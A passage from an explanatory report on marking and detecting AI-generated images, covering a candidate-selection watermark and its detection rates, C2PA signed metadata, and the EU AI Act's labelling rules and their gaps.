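Someone with the key checks an image by computing its code and looking up the score. Compression or a small edit usually leaves the embedding on the same side of most planes, so the code often stays the same. Every candidate has the same chance of release when averaged over all possible keys, which leaves the distribution of images unchanged, so the researchers call the watermark distortion-free. A real operator reuses one key, but this changes the distribution only slightly. The FID between 10,000 watermarked and 10,000 ordinary images was 4.75 to 5.22, compared with 4.64 between two ordinary sets. A distributional distance would therefore be a poor way to find this watermark without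 the key.

The method is weak at detecting single images. An ordinary image has a 1% chance of scoring above 0.99, so that threshold gives a false-alarm rate of 1%. If 32 candidates all have different codes, the chance that the highest score exceeds 0.99 is 1 − 0.99³², or about 28%. In the experiments the detection rate was only 14.6%, partly because some candidates shared codes. No scheme that picks one of N ordinary images can have a detection rate above N times its false-alarm rate, because the detector can flag the released image only if it would flag at least one of the N.

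The table gives detection rates for single images, with the threshold set to flag 1% of unedited images. The new method used 32 candidates and 12 binary digits. For the generative edits, an image-editing model made 80 changes, such as recolouring an object or adding a cat.

| Watermark | Unedited | Compression, blur, noise and colour changes | Cropping and shifting | Generative edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
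| New method | 14.6% | 13.0% | 5.9% | 7.5% |
| Tree-Ring | 100% | 100% | 19.5% | 17.5% |
| Gaussian Shading | 100% | 100% | 1.8% | 7.5% |
| SEAL | 100% | 96.0% | 1.2% | 0% |

Yossef and colleagues emphasise results at a false-alarm rate of 20%, where the new method detected 66.2% of the images with generative edits and Tree-Ring detected 60.0%. That rate is too high for an upload filter, and at 1% Tree-Ring did better in every column of the results table. The new method is more useful for several images from one source, such as a social media account, because their scores can be averaged. With ten images and a false-alarm rate of 1%, it detected every unedited set, 93.3% of sets after compression and similar changes, and 33.9% after cropping or shifting. It also worked with OpenAI's GPT Image, whose internals are closed to outsiders, with an AUROC of 0.815 for one image and 0.978 for five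 when the generator made eight candidates for each released image. However, the method requires the generator to make 8 or 32 images for every one it releases.

A detected watermark is good evidence that an image came from a particular generator if the false-alarm rate is low and the key has stayed secret. It does not show that the content is unchanged. Yossef and colleagues cite an attack that produces different content with the original watermark intact.

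Failing to detect a watermark is much weaker evidence than detecting one. If 10% of a group of cropped images originally carried a Tree-Ring watermark, a positive result at the rates in the table would raise the probability that a given image had carried one from 10% to 68%, while a negative result would lower it only to 8%. Even a perfectly durable watermark would not help identify images from generators that do not use it.

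### Signed metadata

Metadata is information stored in an image file alongside the picture. C2PA, a technical standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, defines a signed record of an image's history. A camera, editing program or generator records what it did, such as taking a photograph or creating a picture with AI. It also computes a hash, a short string of digits that changes if the image data changes, and signs the record and the hash with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

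A valid signature shows that the holder of the key made the record and that nobody has altered the signed data since, but not that the record is true. If someone uses a signing camera to photograph a generated picture on a screen, the camera correctly records that it took the photograph, but the scene in the picture never existed. Anyone checking the signature also has to trust the signer and rely on the signer to protect the key.

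The absence of a signed record is weak evidence of whether an image is synthetic or genuine. ChannelNews' *AI Act*, a trade-press explanation of the European marking rules, notes that exporting, converting, screenshotting or reposting an image can remove its metadata. Many genuine photographs never had a signed record. A watermark can survive some of these changes but carries less information than metadata, so the two methods complement each other.

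### The legal duty to mark generated images

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to add machine-readable marks to generated or manipulated content. According to the law firm Loyens & Loeff's guide *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026), this duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, and the transition period for older systems ended on 2 December. Organisations that use AI to make deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial.

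The EU's law on labelling AI content does not prescribe a particular technology. ChannelNews reports that a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in June 2026, calls for both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. In July the Commission judged the code adequate for meeting the law's obligations. Mondaq's *Commission Assesses Code Of Practice On Transparency Of AI-generated Content* notes that signing the code is not conclusive proof of compliance. Companies that break the rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Nation Thailand's *EU to enforce AI content labelling rules from August 2*.

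Even full compliance would leave many images unmarked. The rules do not require companies to mark content generated before August 2026. Weil's *Code Of Practice On Transparency Of AI-Generated Content* (2026) describes an exception for AI systems that only assist with editing or do not substantially alter the original, so a lightly retouched photograph may legally carry no mark. Santos and Castellanos (2026), in *EU AI Act Transparency Rules Are Now In Effect*, point out a larger gap: once a company has released a model's weights, other people can modify the model to stop it marking its output, and someone who wants to deceive can choose such a model.

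Labelling some generated images can also make people trust unlabelled ones too much. European Law Blog's *Full Steam Ahead, But Towards What?* calls this increased trust the implied authenticity effect. As an example, it describes genuine but unrelated footage of riots that people shared during school protests in France to support false claims. The footage needed no AI label, and a perfect detector of generated images would not have flagged it.
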